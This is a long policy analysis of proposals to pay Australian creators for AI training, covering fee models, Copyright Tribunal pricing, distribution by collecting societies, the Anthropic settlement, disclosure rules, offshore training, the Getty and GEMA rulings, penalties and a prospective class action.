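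The letters also warned that compulsory access would destroy the market for voluntary licences. Schools offer some evidence against this, since they buy subscriptions and take voluntary licences for sheet music while using the statutory licence for other material, according to Copyright Agency. Good Ancestors said its permit would not let companies get around paywalls, so publishers could still sell what was behind them. But a publisher whose articles were free to read would lose most of its bargaining power. Some would probably put more of their work behind paywalls, which would leave the public with less to read.

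The Coalition wanted the government to let the market develop, and noted that the Productivity Commission had recommended waiting three years before creating any AI copyright exemption. A delay would give Copyright Agency time to offer a training licence and show how many developers bought it. But waiting may lead companies to build their training centres elsewhere. In Good Ancestors' view, creators' work would then be subject to other countries' copyright exceptions, and creators would receive little or no payment.

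This is also the best reply to the fear that Australia would become a place to "launder infringement worldwide", as the News/Media Alliance put it. The musician Paul Dempsey likewise warned of a "laundering haven" on a podcast from the Australia Institute, a think tank. The Point reported that Dempsey's band had already found its entire catalogue in material scraped in the United States. A scheme that paid for similar copying in Australia could leave the band better off than it is now, but creators could lose out if companies moved their training to Australia from a country where they would have had to buy licences.

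The Digital Creators Coalition also predicted that models trained under the new rules could not be sold in Europe or the United States, which seems overstated. American judges have accepted some AI training as fair use, so a model would not be unlawful there merely because its developer relied on an Australian licence. The risk is greater in Germany, where the Munich court held that a model can itself contain copies of song lyrics. An Australian training licence would not authorise copies in Germany.

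The Coalition also said payment without permission was unprecedented for AI, and listed Chile, Colombia, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom among the governments that had decided against weakening copyright for AI training. Australia would be taking a risk by going first. But most of those governments had been considering exceptions, so their decisions are weak evidence of whether creators would accept a statutory licence that paid well.

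For AI companies, the main attraction of all these schemes is certainty. A statutory licence could remove the risk that owners a company cannot find will sue it over future copying. Either safe harbour could do the same if it applied to foreign works as well as Australian ones.

None of them would necessarily settle claims over copying that has already happened. IMPF and its co-signatories feared that the permit would legitimise past infringements. The Strategist article promised certainty about training but did not make clear whether this applied only to future training. If the new law covered only future training, a developer could hold a valid licence for its next model and still have to defend claims in court over its last one.

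## Setting the price and dividing the money

Any scheme that pays creators needs a fee and a rule for dividing it. Australia has long experience with both, because its schools, universities and other colleges pay about $91 million a year to copy text and images. Figures for AI-related payments are scarcer and harder to interpret. Even the best-known figure is hard to interpret, the US$1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers to settle an American lawsuit.

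### What a fee could be based on

The simplest fee is a fixed sum for each work. It would pay a self-published novelist as much as a bestselling author, and a developer could calculate its bill from a list of titles. But someone would have to decide what counts as one work. If a haiku and an encyclopedia each earned $100, the encyclopedia's publisher would earn more by licensing every entry separately. Developers would also leave out anything they valued at less than $100, which would include most web pages.

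American law sets a fee for each copy of a song. In 2027 the fee for physical records and permanent downloads will be 13.6 cents per song or 2.62 cents per minute, whichever is more, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). This works because record companies can count the copies they sell. An AI developer might make five copies of a novel while preparing its data, then serve 100 million people from the finished model, so a fee for those five copies would have little to do with what the company gained from the book.

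Australian commercial radio stations pay a share of their revenue for the recordings they play. The Copyright Tribunal raised the rate from 0.4% to 0.55%, according to Creative Industries News' *Australia’s Copyright Tribunal increases the rate for recordings paid by radio stations*. Under a revenue share, creators earn more as the industry grows. For AI, it is hard to decide which revenue counts. A software company may include a chatbot in an office subscription without charging separately for it, and much of a coding assistant's revenue has nothing to do with novels.

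A fee based on the size of the training set, such as a price per million words, would avoid that problem. Developers know how much text they use, so they could predict the cost. But the novelist would earn no more than someone who had written the same number of words in online arguments, unless the scheme set different rates for different kinds of writing. A university training a research model would also owe as much as a company training a commercial one on the same text.

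Charging for outputs would link payment to what people use. This is practical when a product looks up a newspaper article to answer a question, because the company can record which article it used, but much less practical when a model writes from what it learned in training.

Schools use a rougher measure, a flat fee for each student. The AI equivalent would be a fee for each Australian user. Such a fee is cheap to collect but doesn't rise when people use more material. Screenrights complained in its *Year in Review* (2025) that educational use of film and television kept growing while the pool of money rose only with inflation, so owners received less for each use.

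### How the Copyright Tribunal sets a fee

The Copyright Tribunal of Australia often has no open market price to use, because one collecting society sells to one group of buyers. It finds the closest comparable price and adjusts it. *Copyright Agency Limited v University of Adelaide* (2022) shows how much the final price depends on those adjustments. Copyright Agency and 39 universities disagreed about the fee for copying under the education licence from 2019.

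Copyright Agency wanted to start from the $32.5 million the parties had agreed on for 2017–18. The universities preferred the per-page rates the Tribunal had set in 1999. They calculated a fee of $7.24 million from those rates and offered to round it up to $10 million. Justice Perram chose the per-page rates. The parties had agreed on $32.5 million largely to avoid expensive litigation, and had expressly said it did not represent the value of the copying.

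Perram then set a rate of 4.5 cents for a photocopied page, which had risen with inflation to 7.6 cents by 2019. The rate for digital reading lists was higher, at 5.5 cents (9.3 cents after inflation), because students can carry, search and annotate digital copies more easily.

The next step was to count the pages. University surveys suggested that 36.2 million pages were photocopied in 2019. For digital reading lists, Copyright Agency wanted to count every student in a course as receiving every reading. The universities wanted to count 20% of students, since many never open the readings. Perram settled on 75%, partly because a university benefits from making a reading available even to students who ignore it. This gave 244.3 million digital pages.

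Multiplying pages by rates gave $2.75 million for photocopying and $22.72 million for digital use. Perram added 38% to the total to cover collection costs, copying that the surveys missed, and the use of artworks and whole works. He then deducted a small amount for university staff's unpaid contributions to the material, which brought the fee for 2019 to $35.1 million.

Justice Perram converted this to a rate per student, which the parties would periodically recalculate from data on actual use. He rejected a share of university revenue because revenue was hard to define and student numbers were a better guide to copying.

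The 75% figure was an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and it largely determined the outcome. With the universities' figure of 20%, the digital part of the fee would have been about $6.1 million. After the ruling, the parties settled on $31 million a year for 2019 to 2022, less than the Tribunal had awarded, according to Copyright Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The case had begun in 2018, and a dispute over AI that took as long could span several generations of models.

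If Parliament gave the Tribunal the job of pricing AI training, the Tribunal would again need a comparable price and a measure of use. Applying the 2019 digital rate once to each page of a 300-page novel would give $27.90. That rate is for pages supplied to students, and nobody has shown that a page is worth the same to a developer. Starting from the Anthropic settlement would give a figure more than 100 times higher.

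Legislation can also hold a price down. Australian law caps radio's payments for sound recordings at 1% of revenue, and the Tribunal took the cap into account when it set the new rate. The Tribunal found that the cap "has always shaped how the parties negotiate", according to a passage quoted by PPCA, which licenses recordings for labels and artists. A cap on AI fees could influence negotiations in a similar way, even if the agreed fees stayed well below it.

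The choice of comparison is still disputed. On 16 October 2026 the Copyright Tribunal of Australia decided a case about recordings on commercial television in which the two sides again proposed competing benchmarks, according to its *Decisions*. One issue was how much weight to give an earlier agreement between the same parties.

### How Copyright Agency divides the education fees

Schools pay $13 per student each year, for a total of $54 million in 2026, according to Copyright Agency's *Annual Licence Fees from Schools* (2026). Copyright Agency keeps 14.9% for administration and puts 1.5% into a fund for cultural projects, leaving about $45.1 million to distribute. Universities jointly pay $27.5 million for 2026, of which Copyright Agency keeps 16.5% for administration, according to its *Licence fees from universities* (2025). Both agreements end in December 2026, and Copyright Agency (2025)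 expected to spend the year renegotiating them.

To decide who gets the money, the society uses complete records of use where it can get them, surveys of a sample of users, and lists of material that users could have copied. Copyright Agency's *Collecting and distributing royalties* calls these lists "indicative data".

Schools are an example of how money is divided when the records are poor. School surveys stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The society asked the Tribunal for help in May 2021 and was still working on new methods five years later. Its 2026 distribution therefore combined the old surveys with teachers' questionnaires, a trial in seven schools, library borrowing records and lists of recent textbooks. A book from one of these lists usually receives a standard weight taken from past surveys, even if no teacher has reported copying it.

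The university data is more recent but comes from a small sample. In November 2025 the society used new records from four universities, along with titles from earlier surveys. It raised the count for any rarely copied title to the median and capped heavily copied titles at 40,000 copies per faculty. These rules protect small authors from being missed by chance, but they reduce the share going to authors whose work universities copied most.

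The society also sets money aside for creators whose work seldom appears in the data. In 2025 it shared $4.9 million among nearly 8,200 writers, an average of about $600, and $5.3 million among more than 5,600 artists, an average of about $950. These amounts came from several kinds of licence.

An AI scheme could have much better data because a developer's files contain the works themselves. If the developer disclosed those files, the society could match them to a register of owners without surveying anyone.

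More detailed data would not prevent arguments over how to weigh it. Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations* reported that an American appeals court threw out the division of cable television royalties for 2014 to 2017 because of how a copyright board had carried out the final step of that division. The claimants were still disputing the shares years after the broadcasts.

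### What AI companies have paid

Few prices for AI licences are public, and most of those come from press reports. In 2024 HarperCollins reportedly offered US$5,000 per book for a three-year training licence, with the author and publisher sharing the money equally. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp could be worth more than US$250 million, including credits for OpenAI's services, and that Amazon would pay The New York Times US$20 million to US$25 million a year.

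The news deals cover more than training, so dividing their totals by the number of articles would not give a price for training alone. The HarperCollins figure is closer to what the Tribunal would need. But the buyer wanted those particular nonfiction books and would probably have offered less per book for the publisher's whole catalogue, so the novelist could not assume that her crime fiction was worth US$5,000.

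A group of authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and a judge approved a US$1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. It covers about 482,000 books, or roughly US$3,100 each before costs. Owners claimed 440,490 of them, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The money for unclaimed books goes to the other claimants, so fewer claims would have meant larger payments.

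The first payments were due in the week of 23 November and would cover about 70% of each award, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) put this instalment at US$2,203.56 per book, which implies a full award of about US$3,150. Anthropic's stock market listing brought forward its last contribution to the settlement fund.

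These figures are a weak benchmark for the price of training on books, because the court had already accepted the training as fair use and Anthropic was mainly paying to end a dispute over piracy. Fortune (2026) described the money as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude. However, the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that the authors gave up claims over how Anthropic had acquired and copied the books up to August 2025. Anthropic also stated that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

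American law also influenced the amount. A copyright owner who registered a book in time can claim between US$750 and US$150,000 for infringement without proving any loss, and both sides negotiated with those sums in mind. Australian law has no equivalent scale. The threat of very large damages would have raised the settlement and the authors' risk of losing at trial would have lowered it, but neither has much to do with how useful a book is for training.

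Anthropic didn't buy permission to use the books, either. It must destroy the pirated files, subject to any legal duty to preserve them, and the authors can still sue over future copying or over what its models produce. A licence would let a company keep and use the books. The Tribunal would have good reason to give the settlement little weight, as Perram did with the universities' $32.5 million.

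The settlement is a better guide to finding owners. According to the court's *Order on Final Approval* (2026), the administrator gathered addresses from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, the US Copyright Office and companies such as Amazon. Its notices apparently reached owners connected with 99.5% of the books. This is strong evidence that a company can trace the owners of published books, but not that it can trace the owners of anonymous web posts.

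Tracing people is affordable when each payment is large. The authors' lawyers asked to reserve US$18.2 million for costs, according to the Authors Guild, which works out to about US$38 for each book on the list. A similar cost per person would be hard to justify if each creator were owed less than $100.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies earn $2 billion a year in Australia and pay a 1% levy on that amount. The levy would raise $20 million a year. If administration costs 15% of that, the remaining $17 million would give 200,000 creators $85 each if shared equally.

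Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Average payment per creator |
|---|---:|
| No change | $85 |
| The levy is 3% | $255 |
| Administration takes 10% | $90 |
| Only $500 million of revenue counts | $21.25 |
| The levy applies to $40 billion of worldwide revenue | $1,700 |
| Two million creators qualify | $8.50 |
| Publishers and labels receive half | $42.50 |
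| Foreign owners receive 90% | $8.50 |

Administration costs make little difference to what creators receive. Cutting the administration charge by a third would give each creator another $5, so a collecting society could reasonably spend more on administration if that made the division fairer. The revenue base matters far more. If companies persuaded a government to count only revenue from stand-alone chatbots, a 3% levy could raise less than a 1% levy on a broader base.

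Foreign owners would have a strong claim to most of the worldwide figure, so it is less generous than it looks. With a 3% levy on $40 billion and 90% going overseas, each of the 200,000 Australian creators would receive $510.

Dividing the money by use would also change who benefits. If the top 10% of creators received 80% of the original $17 million, they would get $680 each and everyone else would get about $19. Equal shares would give someone who wrote one short story as much as someone who wrote 30 novels. A formula based on the amount of work used would be easier to defend, but many people would then be owed less than it would cost to pay them.

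On the original assumptions, paying every creator $3,000 a year would require a levy of about 35%. The $350 million annual fund alleged in June would provide $1,487.50 each after administration costs, if it went only to these 200,000 people. Creators therefore have reason to object that a small levy would be worth very little to them, although the $17 million it would raise is still more than three times what Copyright Agency set aside for writers in 2025.

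### Tracing outputs to particular works

It would seem fairest to pay creators according to how much their work contributed to a model's output, but this is hard to do because the finished model has no record of what each book contributed. Each passage in the training data altered the same internal numbers as the passages before it. When the model writes about a murder in a country town, it usually doesn't look up any of the crime novels it learned from.

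One way to measure a crime novel's contribution to a model is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. This would cost as much as the original training, and the two models would probably write almost identically, because the new one would still learn much the same things from thousands of other crime novels. Removing all of the crime novels would make a noticeable difference. A scheme that measured only the effect of removing each book individually could therefore pay almost nothing to authors whose books were valuable as a group.

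Economists use the Shapley value to divide money among contributors. Each work's share is the average of what it adds to every possible combination of the other works, and the shares add up to the total value. Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed using it to divide AI revenue in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. The number of combinations doubles with every work added, so an exact calculation is impossible for a million authors. It is more realistic for a few large groups, such as a music catalogue and two newspaper archives.

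Researchers can also estimate a passage's influence without retraining the model. They calculate how the passage would have changed the model's internal numbers, then check whether similar changes would make a particular output more likely. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) applied this method to models with up to 52 billion internal numbers and found that influence was generally spread across many passages. In larger models, the most influential passages tended to share the output's ideas more than its exact words.

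Chang and colleagues (2024) at Google tested a related method on a model with 8 billion parameters in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It was better than earlier methods at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but a conventional text search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. This would be a problem for a payment scheme, because a newspaper that uncovered a scandal might earn less than a website whose wording happened to affect the answer more.

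Word-for-word copying is easier to detect. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, searches trillions of words of training data within seconds for exact matches with a model's output. Its developers warn that a match doesn't prove the passage caused the output. The tool could help a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot had repeated, as long as the chatbot's developer allowed it to search the training data. It would do little for a novelist whose work had influenced the plot or atmosphere of the output but not its wording.

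Some licences already rely on attribution. The Swedish music society STIM requires AI companies to use outside software that tries to trace generated music back to its members' songs. Attribution is easier for a licensed music catalogue than for the whole web, because the society knows which songs are in the catalogue and who owns them. But the software only estimates influence, and songwriters would need a way to challenge its estimates.

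For a national scheme, these methods are more useful for dividing money between broad groups than for calculating an individual author's payment. A collecting society could use them to help split the money between books and news, then divide each group's share according to the number and length of the works in the training data. This would be less precise than a royalty for every output, but authors could check the calculation more easily.

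### Creators, publishers and foreign owners

After a society calculates what a book has earned, the money still has to be divided between the author and publisher. The self-published novelist would keep the whole amount. For other authors, according to Copyright Agency's *New Member Applicants Based Overseas October 2025* (2025), the agency normally requires a publisher that receives a payment to pass on whatever share the contract gives the author.

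Those shares vary widely. Among nearly 12,900 books with registered shares in 2024–25, writers and illustrators were entitled to exactly half of the money for 29% of titles and less than 30% of the money for another 24% of titles. They were entitled to all of it for 15% of titles, because the rights had returned to them. Copyright Agency said the smallest shares often involved an upfront fee or substantial work by the publisher's own staff.

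That year the society allocated about $22.5 million of school fees to books without registered shares, and had no information about how much of that money publishers passed on to creators. To find out whether an AI scheme was helping creators, Parliament would have to make publishers report what they pass on.

The Anthropic settlement used a simpler rule for books outside education, giving the author and publisher half each unless they choose another arrangement. An author with no co-writers would therefore get about US$1,575 from a full award. Contracts decide the shares for educational books, and a court-appointed official settles disputes. An Australian law could set a similar default. It could also guarantee creators a minimum share that no contract could reduce, though publishers might respond by paying smaller advances.

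Artists in Australia are already owed 5% of the price when certain artworks of theirs are resold. Copyright Agency paid out about $1.2 million under this scheme in 2024–25, and 55% went to First Nations artists. A comparable right for AI training would help songwriters and authors who signed away their copyright years before anyone thought of licensing it for AI.

The share of payments that goes to foreign copyright owners depends heavily on what people copy. In 2024–25, foreign owners received 7% of the money Copyright Agency allocated for copying in schools, because teachers mostly copy material written for Australian classrooms. They received 37% of the money for universities. The foreign share for a general-purpose AI model could be far higher than either.

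Copyright Agency has agreements with about 70 societies in other countries, so it would not have to find every foreign author itself. The agreements also bring money to Australians. According to Copyright Agency (2026), the British writers' society ALCS sends it payments for authors who live in Australia, including some who are not Copyright Agency members. In 2024–25, Copyright Agency collected about $5 million from overseas but allocated about $10 million to foreign owners.

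For AI, that difference could shrink if other countries set up similar schemes and paid Australians for training there. The American settlement paid only some Australians. Foreign authors could claim, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* noted that they were less likely to have the US copyright registration that makes fixed damages available. An Australian novelist who had never registered her books in the United States would probably have received nothing, even if Anthropic had downloaded all of them.

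## Disclosure, overseas training and enforcement

Recommendation 31 would be hard to carry out unless someone knew what AI companies had copied. A collecting society needs that information to divide the money, and a novelist needs it to bill or sue a developer. The government could start collecting a flat levy on revenue without it, before anyone had worked out who should receive the money. Most of the copying has taken place overseas, so a complete record might only show that Australian copyright law does not apply.

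### What developers might have to disclose

When a 2024 Senate inquiry asked Amazon, Google and Meta how they used personal and private data, it found their answers evasive, according to Firstpost's *Australia blasts Amazon, Google Meta for 'recklessly stealing data, creativity'*. Companies that won't explain how they use their customers' data are unlikely to disclose voluntarily which novels they trained on.

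California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, requires developers to post a general summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems that developers have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate amount of data, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. A developer could truthfully write that it had used public web pages, some of them under copyright, and a self-published novelist still couldn't tell whether her books were among them. The law has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general rules against unfair business practices.

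The European Union requires something closer to a list of sources. Under its AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. They have to name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of web domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

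This would help a newspaper, whose website might well be in the top 10%. But a developer that collected pages from a million domains could leave 900,000 of them off the list, probably including the novelist's own site. She might see the name of a pirate library and guess that her books were in it, but she could not confirm this from the summary.

A creator could check for her titles only in a searchable list of works. The Atlantic magazine built a similar tool for music in June 2026, when it examined four large datasets circulating among AI developers and let people search them by artist, as Noise11 (2026) reported. APRA AMCOS used the findings to show that the datasets included songs by Midnight Oil, Crowded House and Yothu Yindi.

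A song's presence in a circulating dataset doesn't prove that a particular company trained on it. Open Forum's *The song does not remain the same* added that these datasets often contain only instructions for downloading copyright material, not the material itself, which may make infringement harder for musicians to prove than for authors. A developer's own record of what it downloaded would resolve both problems, but developers are unlikely to produce one unless the law requires it.

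### Trade secrets and cost

Developers object that their choice of training data is a trade secret, because a rival that knew which sources worked well could copy the selection without paying for the experiments behind it. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over its disclosure law, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

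The objection is stronger against publishing a complete list than against disclosure in general. Much of a dataset's value lies in how the developer filters the material, how much of each kind it uses and in what order. An author searching for her own name doesn't need to know any of this. A competitor could still learn a lot by running a million searches, so a government might limit the search tool to verified copyright owners, or have developers give their records to a collecting society that must keep them confidential. The society could then pay the author without telling anyone else what was in the dataset.

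Cost is a harder problem for the open web. A developer may have collected billions of pages, and it can't look up their owners because Australia has no copyright register. But it could record each file's address, date and digital fingerprint while its software checks for duplicates. The society would still have to match the records to people. For published books the work is manageable, as the Anthropic settlement showed. Developers may no longer have complete records for existing models, which is a good reason to limit the detailed duty to new training and to exempt very small companies.

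A disclosure rule also has to deal with companies that leave items out of their disclosures. Auditors could compare a company's list with its download logs, but only if the law required the company to keep them. Parliament could also shift the burden of proof, as a bill introduced by French senators in December 2025 would do. Once there was evidence that a developer had likely used a work, a court would presume that it had, and the developer would have to show otherwise. This would give a company with good records a reason to produce them.

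Developers should also have to disclose where they made their copies. Getty Images, an American picture agency, spent years suing the London company Stability AI over the training of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped the training claim at the end of the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It later urged governments to adopt stronger transparency rules, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*.

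### A novel copied in Virginia and a chatbot used in Sydney

Suppose a developer copies one of the novelist's books onto computers in Virginia, trains a model there and offers it as a chatbot to people in Sydney. The Australian Copyright Act applies to things a person does in Australia, or authorises someone else to do there, so it matters where each step takes place.

The developer's software first downloads the text of the book, making a copy in Virginia. The Act does not cover that copy, even if the novelist lives in Sydney and the text came from an Australian website. If the developer had instead paid a contractor in Melbourne to scan the paperback, the scan would be a reproduction in Australia and the novelist would have a claim. Digital Rights Watch's campaign page *Protect Australian Culture* (2025) argued that copying work for AI without permission infringes section 31 of the Act,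 but that is true only of copying in Australia.

During training, the developer keeps a copy of the book in storage and makes temporary copies in its processors' memory. Stability did the same with its training pictures, using Amazon's cloud service. If all of this happens in Virginia, it does not infringe Australian copyright. That changes if the developer keeps a backup of its dataset in a Sydney data centre, because the backup is a copy in Australia. The Act would not cover the American copying even if an executive in Sydney authorised it, because the copying took place outside Australia.

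Most large developers are probably in this position. Mallesons' *Why are there no copyright class actions*, a law firm's analysis, found little evidence of substantial AI training in Australia, and Chambers' *Copyright and AI training in Australia* noted that the training largely happens offshore. The novelist could still sue in the United States, because owners can sue where the copying took place, as Pinsent Masons pointed out after the Getty ruling. She would face a fair use defence that doesn't exist in Australia.

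If the developer hosts its model in Virginia and sends only the answers to Sydney, no copy of the model enters Australia. To give faster answers, it might instead put a copy on a server in Sydney. That would infringe her copyright only if the model contains her book or the law treats the model as an illegal import.

### Models as copies: Getty and GEMA

After Getty dropped its training claim, it relied on an argument about imports. Under British law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because making it had involved copying Getty's pictures, even if none remained in the finished model.

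The High Court rejected this in November 2025. In the judgment, published by the National Archives, the court accepted expert evidence that the model had learned statistical patterns and could not have stored all its training pictures. One of its datasets was about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte model. The judge concluded that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025).

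Getty came closer to winning than this suggests. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge treated downloading the model in Britain as importing it. She also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have known or had reason to know, partly because of internal messages about Getty's watermarks. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, as a model is, though Taylor Wessing (2026) expected Stability to contest this on appeal.

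In Getty's appeal against Stability AI, the Court of Appeal has to consider whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy of it (Jewson, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2025). The judge, Smith, gave Getty permission to appeal because this question was new and important (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The appeal, heard in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026), cannot decide whether training in Britain is lawful, because Getty abandoned that claim. But if Getty wins, a company could infringe British copyright by importing a model that it had trained entirely in Virginia.

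Getty had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its pictures, although the experts agreed that the model could produce near-identical copies of some training images. Memorisation was central to a Munich case in which GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The regional court ruled on 11 November 2025 that the lyrics were fixed in the model's internal numbers, and that this was a reproduction even though nobody could read them there directly. It also ruled that the text and data mining exception did not cover copies that remained in a finished model. OpenAI appealed.

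The London and Munich rulings differ in their reasoning, but a court could reach a similar result in both cases by treating a model as a copy of only the works it has memorised. This would help famous songwriters more than the novelist. According to the technical summary agreed in the Getty case, the main cause of memorisation is presumed to be duplication in the training data, and a hit song appears on thousands of websites while a self-published crime novel may appear once.

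Neither ruling binds an Australian court, and the Australian rule on imports may suit Getty's argument better than the British rule does. The Australian rule doesn't use the phrase "infringing copy". Instead, it applies when a person imports an article to sell, hire out or distribute in trade, and knew or should have known that making the article in Australia would have infringed copyright. The novelist could argue that the rule covers the model because making it involved copying her book. The developer could reply that the copying was only a step towards making something else. It could also argue that it sells answers, not the model, so it has not imported the model for sale. That defence would help a company less if it lets Australian businesses download its model.

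If the model had memorised her novel, she would have a simpler claim, because putting the model on a Sydney server would reproduce the book in Australia. The Act's exception for temporary copies would not cover those a computer made from a foreign copy if making that foreign copy in Australia would have infringed copyright.

### What the chatbot writes

The chatbot's output is the step most clearly connected with Sydney. If a user there asks for the book's first chapter and the chatbot supplies it nearly word for word, the user's device receives a copy in Australia, and the developer may also have communicated the book to the public there. A short plot summary would usually be lawful.

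The developer might blame the user for asking. The Act holds whoever determines a communication's content responsible for it, and a court could have trouble applying that to a chatbot. In Munich, the court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics because the users' requests were so simple. An adviser to the EU's highest court has since suggested, in a non-binding opinion, that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

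Developers can reduce this risk with filters that block long passages from known books. The filters would protect the novelist from a chatbot that reproduced her work for free, but she would still earn nothing from the training done in the United States. Copyright claims over output are therefore a poor substitute for a payment scheme.

### Making overseas developers pay

Mallesons asked how a licensing scheme could bind developers that train on foreign servers, and how anyone would enforce it when the copying takes place entirely offshore. Parliament could avoid part of this difficulty by basing the duty on a company's business in Australia. For example, it could require any company earning more than a set amount from AI services there to hold licences for the Australian works in its training data, or pay a fee, wherever it trained its models.

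Australian law already works this way in other areas. Valve, an American company that sells computer games online, argued that Australian consumer law did not govern its refund policy, because the company was based in Washington state and its contracts specified that state's law. The Federal Court disagreed and ordered Valve to pay $3 million. The EU takes a similar approach to AI, requiring companies that offer general-purpose models there to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including its opt-outs. According to the AI Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. A preamble guides courts but does not itself create a duty, so an Australian government would do better to put such a rule in the main text of its law.

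Under a rule like this, a company could pay twice for the same book, once where it trained the model and again where it sold access. Parliament could let the company deduct what it had already paid the same owner for the same use. The rule would be harder to apply to models that anyone can download for free, because there may be no seller in Australia to charge. Making each business that uses the model pay instead would shift the cost to local firms that had no part in the copying.

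AI companies could also leave Australia. Facebook blocked news there for about a week in February 2021 in protest at a bill that would have made it negotiate with publishers, and the government amended the bill before it passed. An AI company with little Australian revenue might decide that withdrawing was cheaper than paying, though one with large Australian customers and data centres would have more to lose.

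The government could also reach overseas training through its approval of data centres. If it made copyright licences a condition of approving a site, the condition could cover all the operator's models, including those trained in Virginia. The operator would then owe licence fees under its agreement with the government, whether or not Australian copyright law applied in Virginia.

The government would have the most bargaining power before construction, so the approval would need to let it restrict the site later if the company stopped paying. This approach would charge a developer that invested in Queensland but not a rival that served the same Australian customers from Singapore. A condition on selling AI services would treat them more equally.

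### How large a penalty would have to be

A penalty deters a company only if breaking the rule would cost it more on average than it saves. Suppose a developer owes $100 million in licence fees and has a 10% chance of getting caught if it conceals its copying. If caught, it must pay the fee plus a penalty, which would have to exceed $900 million to deter it, because a 10% chance of paying $1 billion costs the same on average as paying $100 million for certain.

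| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed on top of the $100 million fee |
|---|---:|
| 5% | More than $1.9 billion |
| 10% | More than $900 million |
| 25% | More than $300 million |
| 50% | More than $100 million |

Disclosure rules therefore reduce the penalty that Parliament would need to set. Under Australian consumer law, the maximum penalty for a company can be three times the benefit it gained. In this example the maximum would be $300 million, which would be enough only if the company had more than a one-in-four chance of getting caught. Courts also rarely impose the maximum, and a fine paid five years later deters less than one paid immediately.

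A maximum fine of a few million dollars would do little to deter a company worth more than a trillion. A fine set as a share of worldwide revenue would keep pace with the company's size, but would be difficult to enforce against a business with no Australian assets. Developers might worry more about having to withdraw a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. If a chatbot had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, such an order could cost its developer more than any likely fine. It would also disrupt innocent customers, so a court might reserve it for deliberate concealment.

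### The Shine Lawyers investigation

Private lawsuits could put pressure on developers before Parliament acts. Shine Lawyers opened an investigation concerning visual artists, authors and musicians on 20 November 2026. According to The Queenslander's *Artists eye class action over AI copyright ‘theft’* (2026), the firm is examining whether developers such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic copied music, lyrics, recordings and visual art without consent to train and operate their models.

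The inclusion of operating models matters because hosting and output are more likely than training to have taken place in Australia. Shine has not yet sued anyone. Craig Allsopp, its head of class actions, said the firm's job was "to find out whether Australian creators have a claim".

A federal class action needs at least seven people whose claims arise from similar circumstances and share a substantial legal or factual question. It normally covers everyone who fits the group's description unless they opt out. A creator who misses the notice may gain compensation and doesn't lose the power to stop future copying, as they might under an opt-out licence.

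Mallesons knew of no earlier case of this kind in Australia and gave several reasons. Each member would have to prove ownership, which can be difficult after a work has passed through employers, publishers and labels. Each would also have to show that the developer had copied a substantial part of that work. That should be easier to show for training than for output, because training datasets usually contain whole songs or books. Proving that the developer had the work at all may be harder. When artists sued the image generator Midjourney in the United States, the company objected that they had not identified any work it had used in training, according to Mallesons' *Generative AI and copyright law*.

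Shine could ask the Federal Court to order a developer to hand over documents before the case begins. It would have to show reasonable grounds for believing that a claim might exist, and a match in The Atlantic's search tool might help. The documents could show where the copying took place. If every copy was made in the United States, the Australian claim over training would fail for the same reason as Getty's did in Britain.

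The members would then have to prove their losses, because Australia has no fixed damages for each work. If a creator can't show a lost sale, the court can award the fee that a willing owner and user would have agreed on. Mallesons noted that this fee could be much larger for a bestselling novelist than for an obscure blogger, and that litigation funders might stay away because they could not predict the total. A judge could also end the class action and leave members to sue individually if their claims differed too much.

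These are serious obstacles, but the law firm may have overstated the last two. A court can first decide the questions that all claimants share, such as whether a company's Sydney servers hold infringing copies, and leave individual losses for later. The Federal Court can also award a total sum to a group without fixing each person's amount, if it can assess the total with reasonable accuracy. A music case might meet that test because APRA AMCOS has records of owners and fees, but a case for everyone who has posted a picture online probably would not.

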